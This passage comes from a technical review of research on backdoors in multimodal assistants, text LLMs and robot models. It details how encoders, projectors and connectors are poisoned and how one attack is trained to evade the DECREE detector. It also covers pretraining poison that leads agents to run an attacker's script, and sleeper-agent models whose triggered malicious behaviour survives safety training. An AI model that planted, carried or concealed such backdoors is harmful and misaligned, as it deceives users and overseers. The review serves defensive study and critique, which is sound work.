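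$$\cos\big(g'(I+\tau),\, g(I^*)\big) + \cos\big(g'(I),\, g(I)\big) + \cos\big(g'(I+\delta),\, g(I+\delta)\big)$$

The first term plants the backdoor, and the second keeps the features of clean images unchanged. The third is meant to evade detectors. A backdoored encoder tends to become oversensitive, so small patterns other than the trigger also make it produce similar features for many different images. During training, the attacker repeatedly searches for such a pattern, $\delta$, and trains the altered encoder to respond to it as the original encoder would.

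The projector and the backbone stay clean. Since $W \cdot g'(I+\tau)$ is close to $W \cdot g(I^*)$, the backbone answers any question as if the user had uploaded the target image. In one of Liu and Zhang's examples, a user asks whether a car can keep its speed as it approaches a red light. The clean LLaVA-1.5 answers no, but the backdoored model, given the picture with the trigger, answers yes and describes a tree-lined road.

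Liu and Zhang tested the encoders used by LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 on 10,000 images from five datasets. They counted a caption as a success if it named the main subject of the target image. The attack success rate was 100% on every dataset for LLaVA-1.5 and 98% to 99% for MiniGPT-4. The backdoor also worked 100% of the time in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same encoder, without further training. The false activation rate was 0% for both sizes of LLaVA.

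A faint optimised pattern can also mislead a clean encoder, so Liu and Zhang tested a pattern of the same strength on the original encoder. It produced the target caption 10% to 53% of the time for LLaVA-1.5, depending on the dataset, and at most 3% of the time for MiniGPT-4. Tampering with the encoder therefore accounts for most of the effect, although the pattern alone achieved about half of it for LLaVA-1.5 on photographs taken by blind people.

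They also tested LLaVA-1.5 on triggered images, using eight benchmarks for captioning, question answering and object recognition. They report an average relative error of 77.6%, meaning that scores fell by about that share. A simple average of the falls in their table is about 86%. The same calculation gives about 45% for MiniGPT-4, whose question-answering scores were low from the start and hardly changed. With the trigger present, LLaVA-1.5 still answered about 35% of questions correctly. It scored 54% on yes-or-no questions, which made up over a third of the total, and 14.7% on open-ended questions.

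On clean images, the tampering lowered LLaVA-1.5's CIDEr scores by about four to five points on the three captioning benchmarks, and its scores on the other benchmarks by at most 0.6 points. Someone who tested the altered encoder against the official one might notice the lower captioning scores, but comparing the two files would be quicker.

An attacker who can only poison training data would find this much harder. Liu and Zhang tried two attacks that poison the image-caption pairs used to train a CLIP encoder, Carlini and Terzis's attack and BadCLIP. Neither raised the similarity between triggered images and the target by more than about 0.03. Such poisoning can tie a trigger to a word or category, but it gives the attacker little control over the detailed features that an assistant uses.

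The claim that the best detectors miss BadVision rests on a single test. Liu and Zhang ran DECREE, which searches for the smallest pattern that makes an encoder give different images similar features. It divides that pattern's size by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. BadVision's encoders scored 0.220 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.498 for MiniGPT-4, close to the scores of clean encoders. Encoders backdoored with BadEncoder, an older attack, scored below 0.1 for both models.

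BadVision evaded DECREE, but it had been trained to do so. Without the third training term, its encoder for LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.051, so DECREE would have caught it. Liu and Zhang did not run two other well-known detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS. They argue that neither can apply to an encoder, because both need a list of the classes an attacker might target, which an encoder doesn't have.

Liu and Zhang acknowledge that the changes images undergo as people share them online may destroy the trigger's faint pattern. They also present an untargeted version, which pushes triggered images away from their normal features. It took two hours to make, and it cut LLaVA-1.5's scores on five benchmarks almost to zero.

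### Training only the projector

*ProjLens* (2026) tests whether the projector alone can hold a backdoor. It freezes LLaVA-1.5's encoder and 7-billion-parameter backbone and trains only the two-layer projector, which has about 21 million weights, using a 10% poison rate.

| Payload | Trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Random noise over the whole image | 91.8% |
| Inserted text | Green patch, 14 by 14 pixels, in a fixed place | 98.3% |
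| Wrong description of the whole image | Red prohibition sign in a random place | 97.0% |
| Harmful answer | Whole image redrawn as an oil painting | 82.0% |
| Refusal | Green patch, 7 by 7 pixels | 1.5% |
| Refusal | The same noise, confined to 14 by 14 pixels | 7.65% |

The two failures are informative because LLaVA-1.5's projector converts the features of each image square separately. The encoder divides an image into 576 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. Noise over the whole image lets the projector alter all 576 vectors that it sends to the backbone. A 7-pixel patch covers about a quarter of one square at that resolution, so the projector may receive only one or two slightly unusual vectors.

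But the triggers differed in payload as well as size. The 14-pixel patch had to make the model insert text, while both failed triggers had to make it refuse. A refusal replaces the whole answer, and the successful refusal backdoor used noise over the whole image. Testing the 14-pixel patch with the refusal payload would separate the effect of size from that of payload.

The harmful-answer result needs to be compared with the model's behavior before the attack. The original LLaVA-1.5 gave harmless answers to only 25% of the harmful requests. After the poisoned training, it gave harmless answers to 99% of them without the trigger and 29% with it. The training mostly taught the model to refuse, and the oil-painting trigger returned it to about its original level of compliance.

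The researchers also trained a small classifier to tell triggered images from clean ones, using the average of the tuned projector's output vectors. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71% to 98% for the four working backdoors, and 19% and 56% for the two that failed. *ProjLens* concludes that a backdoor works only if the projector's outputs for triggered images are separable from those for clean images.

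That is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that small triggers barely change a frozen encoder's features. But the scores don't track the ASR closely. The prohibition sign had the lowest F1 score of the four, 71%, but an ASR of 97%. Averaging 576 vectors obscures a small icon, while the backbone processes each vector individually and can still detect it. The classifier was also applied to the projector after training, so its scores don't separate what the training added from what the encoder already supplied.

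### A few directions in the projector's weights

Most of what *ProjLens* contributes concerns how the projector stores the backdoor. Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix by some amount $\Delta W$, and a standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits that change into simple pieces:

$$\Delta W\,h = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot h)\,u_i$$

Each piece adds the direction $u_i$ to the output in proportion to how far the input features $h$ point in the direction $v_i$. The pieces are ordered from largest to smallest by their size, $\sigma_i$. A change made of only a few pieces has low rank.

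The largest piece accounted for less than half of the total change for the harmful-answer backdoor and about 20% for the other three. Training had spread its changes across many small pieces, as ordinary fine-tuning might, so no piece stood out as an obvious mark of poisoning.

The part of the change that matters to the backdoor is much smaller. *ProjLens* subtracts the largest pieces of the change from the poisoned projector and measures how well the model then handles triggered images. The table shows the effect of removing only the largest piece from either the first or the second layer.

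| Payload and measure | Triggered images, before | First layer's largest piece removed | Second layer's largest piece removed | Clean images, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (correct answers) | 6.0% | 20.8% | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Harmful answer (harmless replies) | 28.9% | 86.9% | 37.9% | 99.2% |
| Inserted text (CIDEr) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Wrong description (CIDEr) | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.95 |

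For refusals, removing one piece from the second layer restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. For harmful answers, removing one piece from the first layer produced most of the recovery. Removing even five pieces barely helped with inserted text, and for wrong descriptions, removal recovered less than half of the normal score. The rule that a backdoor sits in a few directions therefore holds well for two of the four payloads, and the layer that matters differs between those two.

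The reverse experiment, run with the refusal payload, added pieces of the change to the original, clean projector. Adding only the largest piece gave an ASR of 0%. Adding the three largest in both layers gave 75.4%, and the best result was 89.1%, close to the fully poisoned projector's 91.8%. This is stronger evidence than the removal experiment because it shows that a small part of the change is enough to create the backdoor. These percentages match whole numbers out of 183 test questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

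Using this as a repair requires a copy of the projector from before the poisoning. A developer who did the fine-tuning has one, but someone who downloaded a finished assistant may not, and without it they can't do the subtraction.

*ProjLens* also looked for individual neurons that respond only to the trigger, like the filters Gu and colleagues had seen in their backdoored digit classifier. Across the projector's hidden layer, neurons fired about as strongly and as often on triggered images as on clean ones. This makes a large group of trigger neurons unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a small group, because the test compared distributions for the whole layer, and a handful of specialised neurons among about 4,000 would hardly change them.

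### A shared direction towards the payload

To see what the changed weights do, *ProjLens* compares the 576 vectors that the projector outputs for the same image before and after the poisoned training. All of them moved, and the main direction of movement was nearly the same from image to image, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.95 for the refusal backdoor and above 0.99 for the other three payloads. The vectors moved in the same direction for clean and triggered images.

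The researchers then checked which words in the backbone's vocabulary the direction resembles. For the refusal backdoor, the words that appeared most often included "given", "nor", "I" and "m". Three of them occur in the planted refusal, which begins "I'm sorry".

The distance moved varied from vector to vector. It was closely related to the length (norm) of the encoder's feature vector for that square of the image, with a correlation above 0.95. If $h_j$ is the feature vector for square $j$ and $v$ the shared direction, the movement is roughly

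$$\Delta e_j \approx c\,\|h_j\|\,v$$

where $c$ is a constant for that image. *ProjLens* proposes that this is how the backdoor works. Training teaches the projector to push every image towards the payload. A trigger changes the norms of some feature vectors, which changes how far the projector pushes them, and in triggered images the push is enough to change the answer.

As this predicts, the attack also makes the payload more likely on clean images. Before the attack, the model gave each token of the planted refusal an average probability of 13.3% on clean images, given the tokens before it. After the attack, the average was 50.9% on clean images and 97.1% on triggered ones. *ProjLens* calls this a latent risk that the ASR misses. The risk of a complete refusal is smaller than these figures suggest, because they are averages per token. If each token of a 20-token refusal had a probability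 of 50.9%, the probability of the whole refusal would be $0.509^{20}$, or about one in 730,000.

One gap in this account is that the correlation with the norm would probably appear without a backdoor. A weight matrix is linear, so if one feature vector is twice as long as another and points the same way, $\Delta W$ shifts its output twice as far. The projector's nonlinear step makes this only approximate, but most changes to the weights would still produce a strong correlation. A direct test of the mechanism would be to lengthen the feature vectors of a clean image and check whether the refusal appears.

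The other gap is that *ProjLens* compares the poisoned projector with the projector before any fine-tuning. The shared direction therefore combines the effects of the poisoned examples and the clean ones, which outnumber them ten to one. Some of the agreement across images may come from the projector adapting to short answers or a particular caption style. The refusal words are good evidence that the poison contributed to the direction for that payload, and a comparison with a projector tuned on the same data without the poison would show how much.

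### The connector attack

In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) also tamper with only the projector, or connector. They attack PandaGPT, NExT-GPT and ChatBridge, assistants that accept sound as well as images. The attacker publishes a poisoned connector, which a developer combines with an encoder and a backbone from official sources.

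The attacker takes one sample, such as a photograph, and makes 49 variants of it by cropping, flipping and blurring. They train the connector to turn all 50 into vectors that make the backbone write "This is a backdoor". To preserve normal behaviour, they also train on 450 clean samples and add penalties for drifting from the original connector. The attacker then averages the connector's output over the 50 poisoned samples to get one target point in the backbone's input space.

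To activate the backdoor, the attacker adjusts an ordinary photograph or sound recording until its vectors land near that point. The input can be a different type from the one used for poisoning. With PandaGPT, a connector poisoned through an image gave an ASR of 99.5% for adjusted images and 99.2% for adjusted sounds. A connector poisoned through a sound gave 74.5% for images. On ChatBridge, whose connector is more complex, the ASR across types was 61% and 89%. The text results come from adjusting the encoder's internal vectors, not real words, so they don't show that anybody could type such a trigger.

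It isn't clear how much poisoning the connector helps the attack. When Wang and colleagues adjusted each input directly against an unpoisoned connector, the target sentence appeared 81.5% of the time for images, 98.5% for sounds and 99.2% for text. Based on those figures, poisoning adds 18 percentage points for images and less than one for sounds and text.

The attacker in this scenario has copies of all the model's parts, so they could also run the direct method offline. They must also compute each activating input separately, and they change pixel values by up to 32/255, four times the limit in BadVision. The attack is closer to an ordinary adversarial image than to a trigger that an attacker can stamp on any picture.

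The backbone in these experiments is a clean, official copy, and it writes the planted sentence when it receives the right vectors, so it could produce the payload before the attack. This implies that poisoning a projector only gives the attacker a convenient way to send those vectors. For most photographs, there was already a way to send them through the clean projector.

This suggests that in a projector-only backdoor, the projector turns the trigger into something like a hidden prompt, written in vectors instead of words, which the unmodified backbone then follows. That fits the refusal words that *ProjLens* found in the shared direction. On this view, a payload is easier to plant in the projector if some input already makes the backbone produce it, as with refusals and short phrases.

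Wang and colleagues also planted ordinary visual triggers in PandaGPT's connector, using the same data and computing budget as their own attack. The ASR was 66.8% for a patch, 70.8% for a picture blended over the image, 56.2% for image warping and 63.4% for a wave pattern. TrojVLM reached 39.0%, although it had exceeded 97% in its own tests with far more data. A small connector can evidently hold a standard backdoor, but not reliably when trained on so little data.

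### The language backbone

Contrary to *ProjLens*, *ImgTrojan* attributes the effect of its poison mainly to the language backbone. The researchers repeated their attack on LLaVA-1.5, varying which weights training could update. The table gives the ASR for their two jailbreak texts.

| Trainable weights | ASR for the two jailbreak texts |
|---|---|
| Projector only | 8.8% and 22.3% |
| Four layers in the middle of the backbone | 62.7% and 65.2% |
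| Last four layers of the backbone | 31.6% and 44.9% |

The projector-only results are close to the rates with no attack, 8.8% for the clean fine-tuned copy and 21.6% for the original model. Training four middle layers got both texts above 60%, a rate the weaker text never came near in the main experiments.

Viewing the backdoor as a hidden prompt suggests a likely reason. The ImgTrojan payload is a long passage that the model has to reproduce word for word when it is given one particular photograph. Getting a frozen backbone to do this by sending it a few hundred vectors is much harder than getting it to refuse. If the backbone can change, it can memorise the passage directly. The last four layers may do worse because they act after the backbone has combined most of the information from the image and the question, but the experiment doesn't test that.

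This test, like the others, shows where the attack can succeed when training is confined to one part of the model. It doesn't show that the backbone held the whole backdoor in the main experiments, which trained the projector and the backbone together.

A backdoor can also sit in the backbone without any poisoned images. *Under the Skin* starts with a backdoor that has a typed trigger, and Wang and colleagues build an image that activates it. They call this backdoor infection, although the attack changes no weights and only gives the attacker another way to reach the existing backdoor.

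The method assumes that the trigger's vector activates the payload wherever it appears in the input, including among the image vectors. Wang and colleagues limit this claim to models that put image and word vectors into one sequence, as LLaVA does. Models such as OpenFlamingo pass image information to the backbone through separate layers, so an image vector doesn't take the place of a word.

The proof that a matching image must exist assumes that the encoder and projector can be run backwards. In practice nobody can do this, so the attacker searches for the image by adjusting it gradually. The search only requires calculations through the encoder and projector, which have a few hundred million weights, compared with billions in the full model.

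Wang and colleagues planted typed backdoors in 13 public models and scored the image trigger by how much of the typed trigger's effect it reproduced:

$$R = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{image}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{none}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{text}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{none}}}$$

If the payload appears 10% of the time with no trigger, 80% with the typed word and 45% with the image, then $R$ is 0.5. The calculation excludes answers that are empty or contain a sentence in another language, so an adjusted image that sometimes makes the model produce nonsense would look more successful than it is.

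Infection and the connector attack both steer an image towards a chosen point in the backbone's input space. The connector attack uses a point to which a clean backbone already responds as the attacker wants, whereas infection relies on earlier text poisoning to give the point its meaning. Without that poisoning, the backbone would treat the point as an ordinary word.

### Why the results differ

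The experiments disagree much less once their set-ups are side by side.

| Trainable part | Trigger | Payload | Poison rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder (Liu and Zhang) | Optimised faint pattern | Answers about a different image | Attacker controls training | 98–100% |
| Projector (*ProjLens*) | 14-pixel patch, icon, or change to the whole image | Four different payloads | 10% | 82–98% |
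| Projector (*ProjLens*) | 7-pixel patch, or noise in a small area | Refusal | 10% | 1.5% and 7.65% |
| Projector (*ImgTrojan*) | One complete photograph | Long jailbreak text | 1% or less | 8.8% and 22.3% |
| Middle of the backbone (*ImgTrojan*) | One complete photograph | Long jailbreak text | 1% or less | 62.7% and 65.2% |
| Projector and backbone (*BackdoorVLM*) | Small patch of noise | Refusal | 1%, then 5% | 0.0%, then 99.0% |

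*ProjLens* used at least ten times as high a poison rate as *ImgTrojan*, and its payloads were short or already within the model's abilities. Either difference could explain why the projector was enough in *ProjLens* but useless in *ImgTrojan*. *ProjLens* also taught one trigger across many images, whereas *ImgTrojan*'s model had to learn each photograph separately. An experiment that planted both kinds of payload in the projector at both poison rates would show whether payload or poison rate matters more.

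Trigger size matters even when the backbone is trainable. In *BackdoorVLM*, a small patch was a weak trigger, though more poison made up for it. In *ProjLens*, a 7-pixel patch failed even with 10% poison, so extra poison may not be enough for a trigger that small when only the projector is trainable. The patches and training schedules differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

BadVision avoids all of these limits because its attacker can change the encoder's features directly, using any loss, instead of working with a frozen encoder. BadVLA, the attack on robot arms, has the same advantage, so it could begin with an ordinary visual trigger.

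None of these experiments takes a model whose projector and backbone were trained together on poisoned data, restores one part at a time and measures what remains of the backdoor. That test would show where a backdoor settles, and it should take little effort. A developer who tuned the backbone with LoRA can switch off the adapter to return the backbone to its original weights, then switch it back on and restore the old projector. As the toy model shows, it could turn out that both swaps disable the backdoor, or that neither does.

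### Inspecting or replacing one part

A developer can run that test only if they know the trigger, because the payload doesn't appear without it. Someone who only suspects a backdoor has to choose which part of the model to inspect or replace, and can't check whether doing so helped.

The vision encoder is the easiest part to deal with. Many assistants use a public encoder without modification, so the developer can compare their file with the official release and treat any difference as a reason to reject it. This comparison is impossible if a supplier has openly fine-tuned the encoder for a new purpose, because no official version exists. Replacing a tampered copy of a public encoder should also be simple. The tampered encoder for LLaVA-1.5 kept the features of clean images very close to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.95, so the existing projector should work with the official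 encoder.

A projector is made for one pairing of encoder and backbone, so its supplier may be the only source. Wang and colleagues report a cosine similarity above 0.97 between the weights of their poisoned projectors and clean ones. That similarity helps the attacker only if the developer has a clean version to compare against, and that developer could use the clean version instead. Otherwise, the developer can train a new projector, which is much less work than training a backbone.

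Repairing a suspect connector is harder to judge than replacing it. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned connector on clean data for 20 passes, the adjusted images still worked 81.0% of the time, and they conclude that fine-tuning isn't enough to remove the backdoor. But direct adjustment had worked 81.5% of the time on an unpoisoned connector, so the remaining success may have little to do with the backdoor. Pruning 40% of the connector cut the success rate for images to 4.0% but reduced caption quality.

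A backbone with a typed backdoor remains vulnerable after the developer replaces the encoder and the projector, although the attacker would have to compute a new image for the new parts.

Replacing a single part is a reasonable repair when the developer knows that only that part came from an untrusted source. If the training data may be poisoned, every weight that training could change is suspect, and the developer would have to restore the projector and backbone to their versions from before fine-tuning and retrain them on trusted data.

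## Whether later training removes the backdoor

Only a developer who kept the earlier version of a model can go back to it. Someone who downloads a finished assistant usually trains it further to suit their own product. They may reasonably hope that this removes any backdoor, since training on new data often makes a network lose things it learned before.

Later training comes in several kinds. Clean fine-tuning uses unpoisoned examples of ordinary tasks, such as reading invoices for an accounting app. Safety fine-tuning uses harmful requests paired with refusals, or pairs of answers with the safer one marked as better. In adversarial training, the developer searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, then trains it to behave properly on them. A developer who does any of this usually doesn't know about the backdoor. A later section covers methods for removing backdoors on purpose.

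### Why a backdoor can survive

Later training data almost never contains the trigger, and a toy model shows how little effect such data has on the backdoor. Let $h$ be an input's feature vector, of length 1, and let $s = w \cdot h$ be a score that sets the probability of the payload, $\sigma(s)$, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as before. Suppose an ordinary photograph scores −4, so the payload appears 1.8% of the time. The same photograph with the trigger has features $h'$ and scores 2, so the payload appears 88% of the time. If the developer trains on the ordinary photograph with its correct answer, one step at learning rate $\eta$ changes the triggered photograph's score by

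$$\Delta s' = -\eta\,\sigma(s)\,(h\cdot h')$$

The factor $\sigma(s)$ is the false activation rate. When it is near zero, the model already answers ordinary photographs correctly, so training has almost nothing to correct. The factor $h \cdot h'$ measures how much the features of the photographs with and without the trigger overlap. If the trigger changes the features a lot, correcting the model's answer to one photograph barely affects its answer to the other.

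With a learning rate of 1, the model gives the payload for the triggered photograph only half the time after about 450 steps if the overlap is 0.9, 2,900 steps if it is 0.5, and 1.2 million if it is 0.2. Training on the triggered photograph itself, with its correct answer, achieves the same reduction in three steps.

Real fine-tuning is messier than the toy model because a new task can start with a high loss and move the weights a long way, which may break a backdoor by accident. The toy model predicts only that a backdoor should last longest when its false activation rate is low, its trigger changes the features strongly, and the later training uses tasks similar to those the model can already do.

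Safety fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place. If an attacker has taught the model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger is present, the model already answers the developer's refusal examples correctly, so training on them may change little. Adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and trains on them, can do better, but only if the search finds the trigger. If it finds only near-copies of the trigger, training the model to respond correctly to them may make the backdoor more precise, since attackers can use the same method to narrow a backdoor.

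### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained text-only language models to behave well until a trigger appeared and then to act maliciously. The triggered behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, according to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Li and Fung (2025) add in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* that standard safety training can teach such models to hide the backdoor better.

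The researchers who planted these backdoors controlled the training, as an attacker who supplies the model would. The experiment therefore shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not how often one planted with a few poisoned examples would survive.

*Conditional misalignment* also describes a possible explanation, from work by Lasnier and colleagues on backdoors that make a model switch language. The trigger activates parts of the network that overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language. The backdoor seems to reuse an existing ability, so training that preserves the ability would tend to preserve what the trigger activates. This resembles the projector-only backdoors described earlier, which seem to work by sending the unmodified backbone something like a hidden prompt.

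### Text triggers that fade and text triggers that last

Other text-only studies found that some backdoors fade quickly. Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, first removed the safety training of three chat models (two sizes of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo) without a trigger, by fine-tuning them on 87 harmful requests with answers, mixed with 400 ordinary conversations. The models then complied with at least 99.7% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. Realignment with 20 refusal examples, plus 400 ordinary conversations for the Llama models, cut this to 0% for all three. The toy model predicts this, because refusal training has a great deal to correct in a model that complies with every harmful request.

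They then planted backdoors that made the models comply only when a trigger followed the request. With a few words as the trigger, more than 90% of the benchmark's harmful requests succeeded. But such short triggers hardly worked after the first round of realignment, according to a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. Long sentences still worked as triggers more than 80% of the time after a more intensive round.

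Cao and colleagues link a backdoor's persistence to the activation patterns inside the model. A trigger of a few words at the end of a long request probably changes those patterns very little, so the refusal the model learns for the plain request carries over to the triggered one. A long trigger changes more of the input, so the patterns for the two requests overlap less.

Rare-word triggers can also weaken when the later training is unrelated to safety. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted a fixed refusal in three small language models by poisoning a sentiment-classification dataset. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of the same task. This cut the ASR of an ordinary trigger from 87% to 4% on the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2, from 46% to 0% on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and from 100% to 70% on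 the smallest Qwen.

Cui and colleagues also built a trigger meant to last, and it kept an ASR of 100% on all three models after the same clean fine-tuning. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on clean examples and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on backdoored ones, $L_b$. After one clean training step,

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b\cdot g_c$$

Before releasing the model, the attacker picks a trigger for which the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean-task loss point in similar directions. Each later training step that improves the clean task then also strengthens the backdoor.

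The measurements only partly fit this account. The cosine similarity between the gradients was 0.60 for the lasting trigger and 0.20 for an ordinary one that dropped to 70%. Cui and colleagues describe the ordinary trigger's gradients as conflicting, but a positive similarity means a clean step should still have strengthened the backdoor slightly. They measured the similarity only at the model's last layer, which may be why it doesn't predict the drop.

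The lasting trigger did weaken under one kind of training, tuning on coding and mathematics problems without the sentiment data. The attack success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on the sentiment task fell to 81%. Mixing the clean sentiment examples back in returned the attack success rate to 100% and accuracy to 88%. Developers often mix in old data so that a model keeps its abilities, and here that also preserved the backdoor.

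### Backdoors planted in pretraining

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a full training process instead of a single round of tuning. They trained language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The poisoned text was meant to make a model write a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script whenever its input contained a file path with the targeted company's name. The researchers then turned the models into agents that write terminal commands, using only clean data for supervised tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

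In the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 92.0% after supervised tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Final rates were lower in the smaller models, at 51.9% for 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for 0.6 billion. None of the poisoned models produced the payload on a set of ordinary shell tasks.

For these rates, a prompt counts as a success if the payload appears at least once in 32 tries. A rate of 92.7% could therefore mean a success rate of only about 8% per try. An 8% rate is still serious for an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day, but the 92.7% figure isn't comparable with the single-try rates in most of this report.

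The payload rarely appeared straight after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the chat format. Supervised tuning on clean data then taught them the format, and the backdoor began to work. A developer who checked only the pretrained model would have underestimated the danger.

A rare string of symbols was a much weaker trigger, with rates of 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% after the three stages in the largest model. The later stages reduced its effect only a little, whereas Cui and colleagues' ordinary trigger faded.

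### ImgTrojan after 10,000 clean examples

There is much less evidence on assistants that read images. *ImgTrojan* includes one test, on the LLaVA-1.5 model whose training data contained 92 photographs captioned with jailbreak text. The researchers fine-tuned this model further on 10,000 random clean examples from LLaVA's visual instruction data. They measured attack success as before, with the harmful request sent either after the description of the photograph or in the same message as the photograph.

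| Jailbreak text and delivery | ASR before clean tuning | ASR after clean tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger text, two turns | 83.5% | 20.3% |
| Stronger text, one message | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| Weaker text, two turns | 28.1% | 39.6% |
| Weaker text, one message | 0.4% | 28.4% |

The paper concludes that the attack success rate stays comparable in three of the four settings and that the backdoor is hard to erase. But the rate fell by 63 percentage points in the fourth setting, which produced the paper's main result. "Comparable" is also an odd word for a rise from 0.4% to 28.4%.

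Three of the four final rates are close to 21.6%, the original LLaVA's rate with no attack, which suggests that the clean instruction data mostly returned the model to its original behaviour. That data seems to have removed most of the stronger backdoor and also reversed the effect of caption training without poison, which had lowered the rate to 8.8%.

The caption scores are consistent with this. Clean tuning lowered the BLEU score of the model poisoned with the stronger text from 6.77 to 2.36, compared with 1.87 for the original LLaVA. The model had lost much of the caption style it had learned alongside the poison.

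The researchers had a copy tuned on unpoisoned captions, but they did not train it on the same 10,000 clean examples, so the experiment cannot show how much of the remaining 20.3% is due to the poison. If that copy had ended up at about 20%, the stronger backdoor would have left no measurable effect. If it had stayed at 8.8%, more than half of the 20.3% would be due to the poison.

The weaker text gives better evidence that the backdoor persists. Its two-turn rate of 39.6% is 18 points above the original model's rate. If each figure rests on about 460 answers, as the percentages in the main experiment suggest, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes a model better at conversation and so less likely to refuse. That could explain why the rate rose, but it would also apply to a model without a backdoor.

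The success rate depends on both whether the tuned model still produces the planted text and whether it obeys that text. The model might have kept the text and become less likely to obey it, or lost the text and become more compliant in general. Counting how often the model still wrote out the text when shown one of the photographs would have helped separate these effects.

The result doesn't fit the toy model very well, because a whole photograph should be a distinctive trigger, yet the stronger backdoor collapsed. One possible reason is that the payload was a long passage the model had to reproduce word for word. Clean tuning doesn't have to target such a passage directly, because any change that makes the model more likely to start a normal description would stop the passage from appearing.

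### A tampered encoder after 30,000 clean images

When the backdoor is in the vision encoder, ordinary fine-tuning often can't remove it, because developers usually keep the encoder frozen. Clean fine-tuning, safety fine-tuning and adversarial training then change only the projector and the backbone, so the encoder still gives a triggered image nearly the same features as the attacker's target image. The backbone would have to learn to ignore those features, but it also needs them to describe the real target image correctly.

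Liu and Zhang tested a harder case for the attacker, in which the owner also trains the encoder. They tuned their BadVision encoder for LLaVA-1.5 on 30,000 clean Flickr images, passing through the set three times. This weakened the backdoor slightly. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 94.7%, 94.0% and 93.8% on three datasets, and the similarity between triggered images and the target image fell from about 0.85 to 0.79.

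Part of this persistence doesn't depend on the encoder's altered weights, because a pattern of the same strength misled even the untampered encoder up to 53% of the time. The attack success rate would probably have stayed above zero even if clean tuning had completely erased the tampering, though the 94% is still far above 53%.

Tuning on the Flickr photographs also left little to correct, because the attack had trained the encoder to keep its normal features on clean images. Tuning it on a very different kind of image, such as X-rays, would change it more and might damage the backdoor more. Liu and Zhang report only one encoder, one dataset and one length of training, and they don't say what the encoder was trained to do during the clean tuning.

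### Robot models that owners adapt

Owners of robot models nearly always train them further, because each robot and workplace is different. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor, INFUSE, to survive this training. The attacker tampers with a public base model before its release and cannot control what the owner does with it afterwards.

The attack relies on fine-tuning changing some parts of a model far more than others. Adapting a version of OpenVLA to new tasks mostly changed the module that outputs movements and the module that reads the robot's own joint positions. The vision encoder, the projector and the language backbone changed 100 to 1,000 times less. The attacker therefore freezes the parts that owners usually change and plants the backdoor only in the stable ones.

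The earlier toy example, in which the payload needs the product of two weights to reach 3, shows why freezing the other parts matters. If the attacker trains both weights, fine-tuning that resets either one disables the backdoor. If the attacker trains only the stable weight, that weight has to reach 3 alone, so resetting the other one changes nothing.

Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor with demonstrations that paired an everyday object, such as a blue mug, with harmful movements. They then tuned the model on clean demonstrations from the four LIBERO task suites, as an owner would. The table gives simple averages over the four suites after this tuning. The ASR is calculated as in the BadVLA experiments, by multiplying the performance lost when the trigger is present by the share of ordinary performance that remains.

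| Attack on OpenVLA | Tasks completed without trigger | Tasks completed with trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 95.4% | – |
| Ordinary poisoning with a patch | 92.9% | 87.6% | 7.8% |
| BadVLA | 87.1% | 62.2% | 31.7% |
| Backdoor trained into the whole model | 92.2% | 53.3% | 42.2% |
| Backdoor trained into the unstable parts | 85.3% | 82.9% | 10.8% |
| INFUSE (stable parts only) | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |

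Zhou and colleagues give the attack success rates before the owner's tuning only in a chart, where the rate stays high throughout for INFUSE and drops sharply for the other attacks. After tuning, ordinary poisoning had almost no effect, and the robot completed only five percentage points fewer tasks with the trigger in view.

Even the 10.8% for the unstable parts overstates that backdoor's effect, because the formula counts the model's general loss of skill as if the trigger had caused it. On one suite, the model completed 76.0% of tasks without the trigger and 77.5% with it, so the trigger did no harm, yet the formula gives an ASR of 15.3%.

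The strongest evidence for this explanation is the comparison between training the whole model and training only the stable parts. When the attacker trains the whole model, the stable parts change too, but the backdoor then seems to rely partly on weights that the owner later changes. How well fine-tuning works as a safeguard therefore depends on where the attacker put the backdoor as well as on how much the owner trains.

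The attack also survived clean tuning on other models. Its average ASR afterward was 85.9% on $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor to the model that FlowHijack attacked, compared with 45.2% for BadVLA. On SpatialVLA, which the researchers tuned on demonstrations from a different source, the average was 91.7%, compared with 39.4% for BadVLA.

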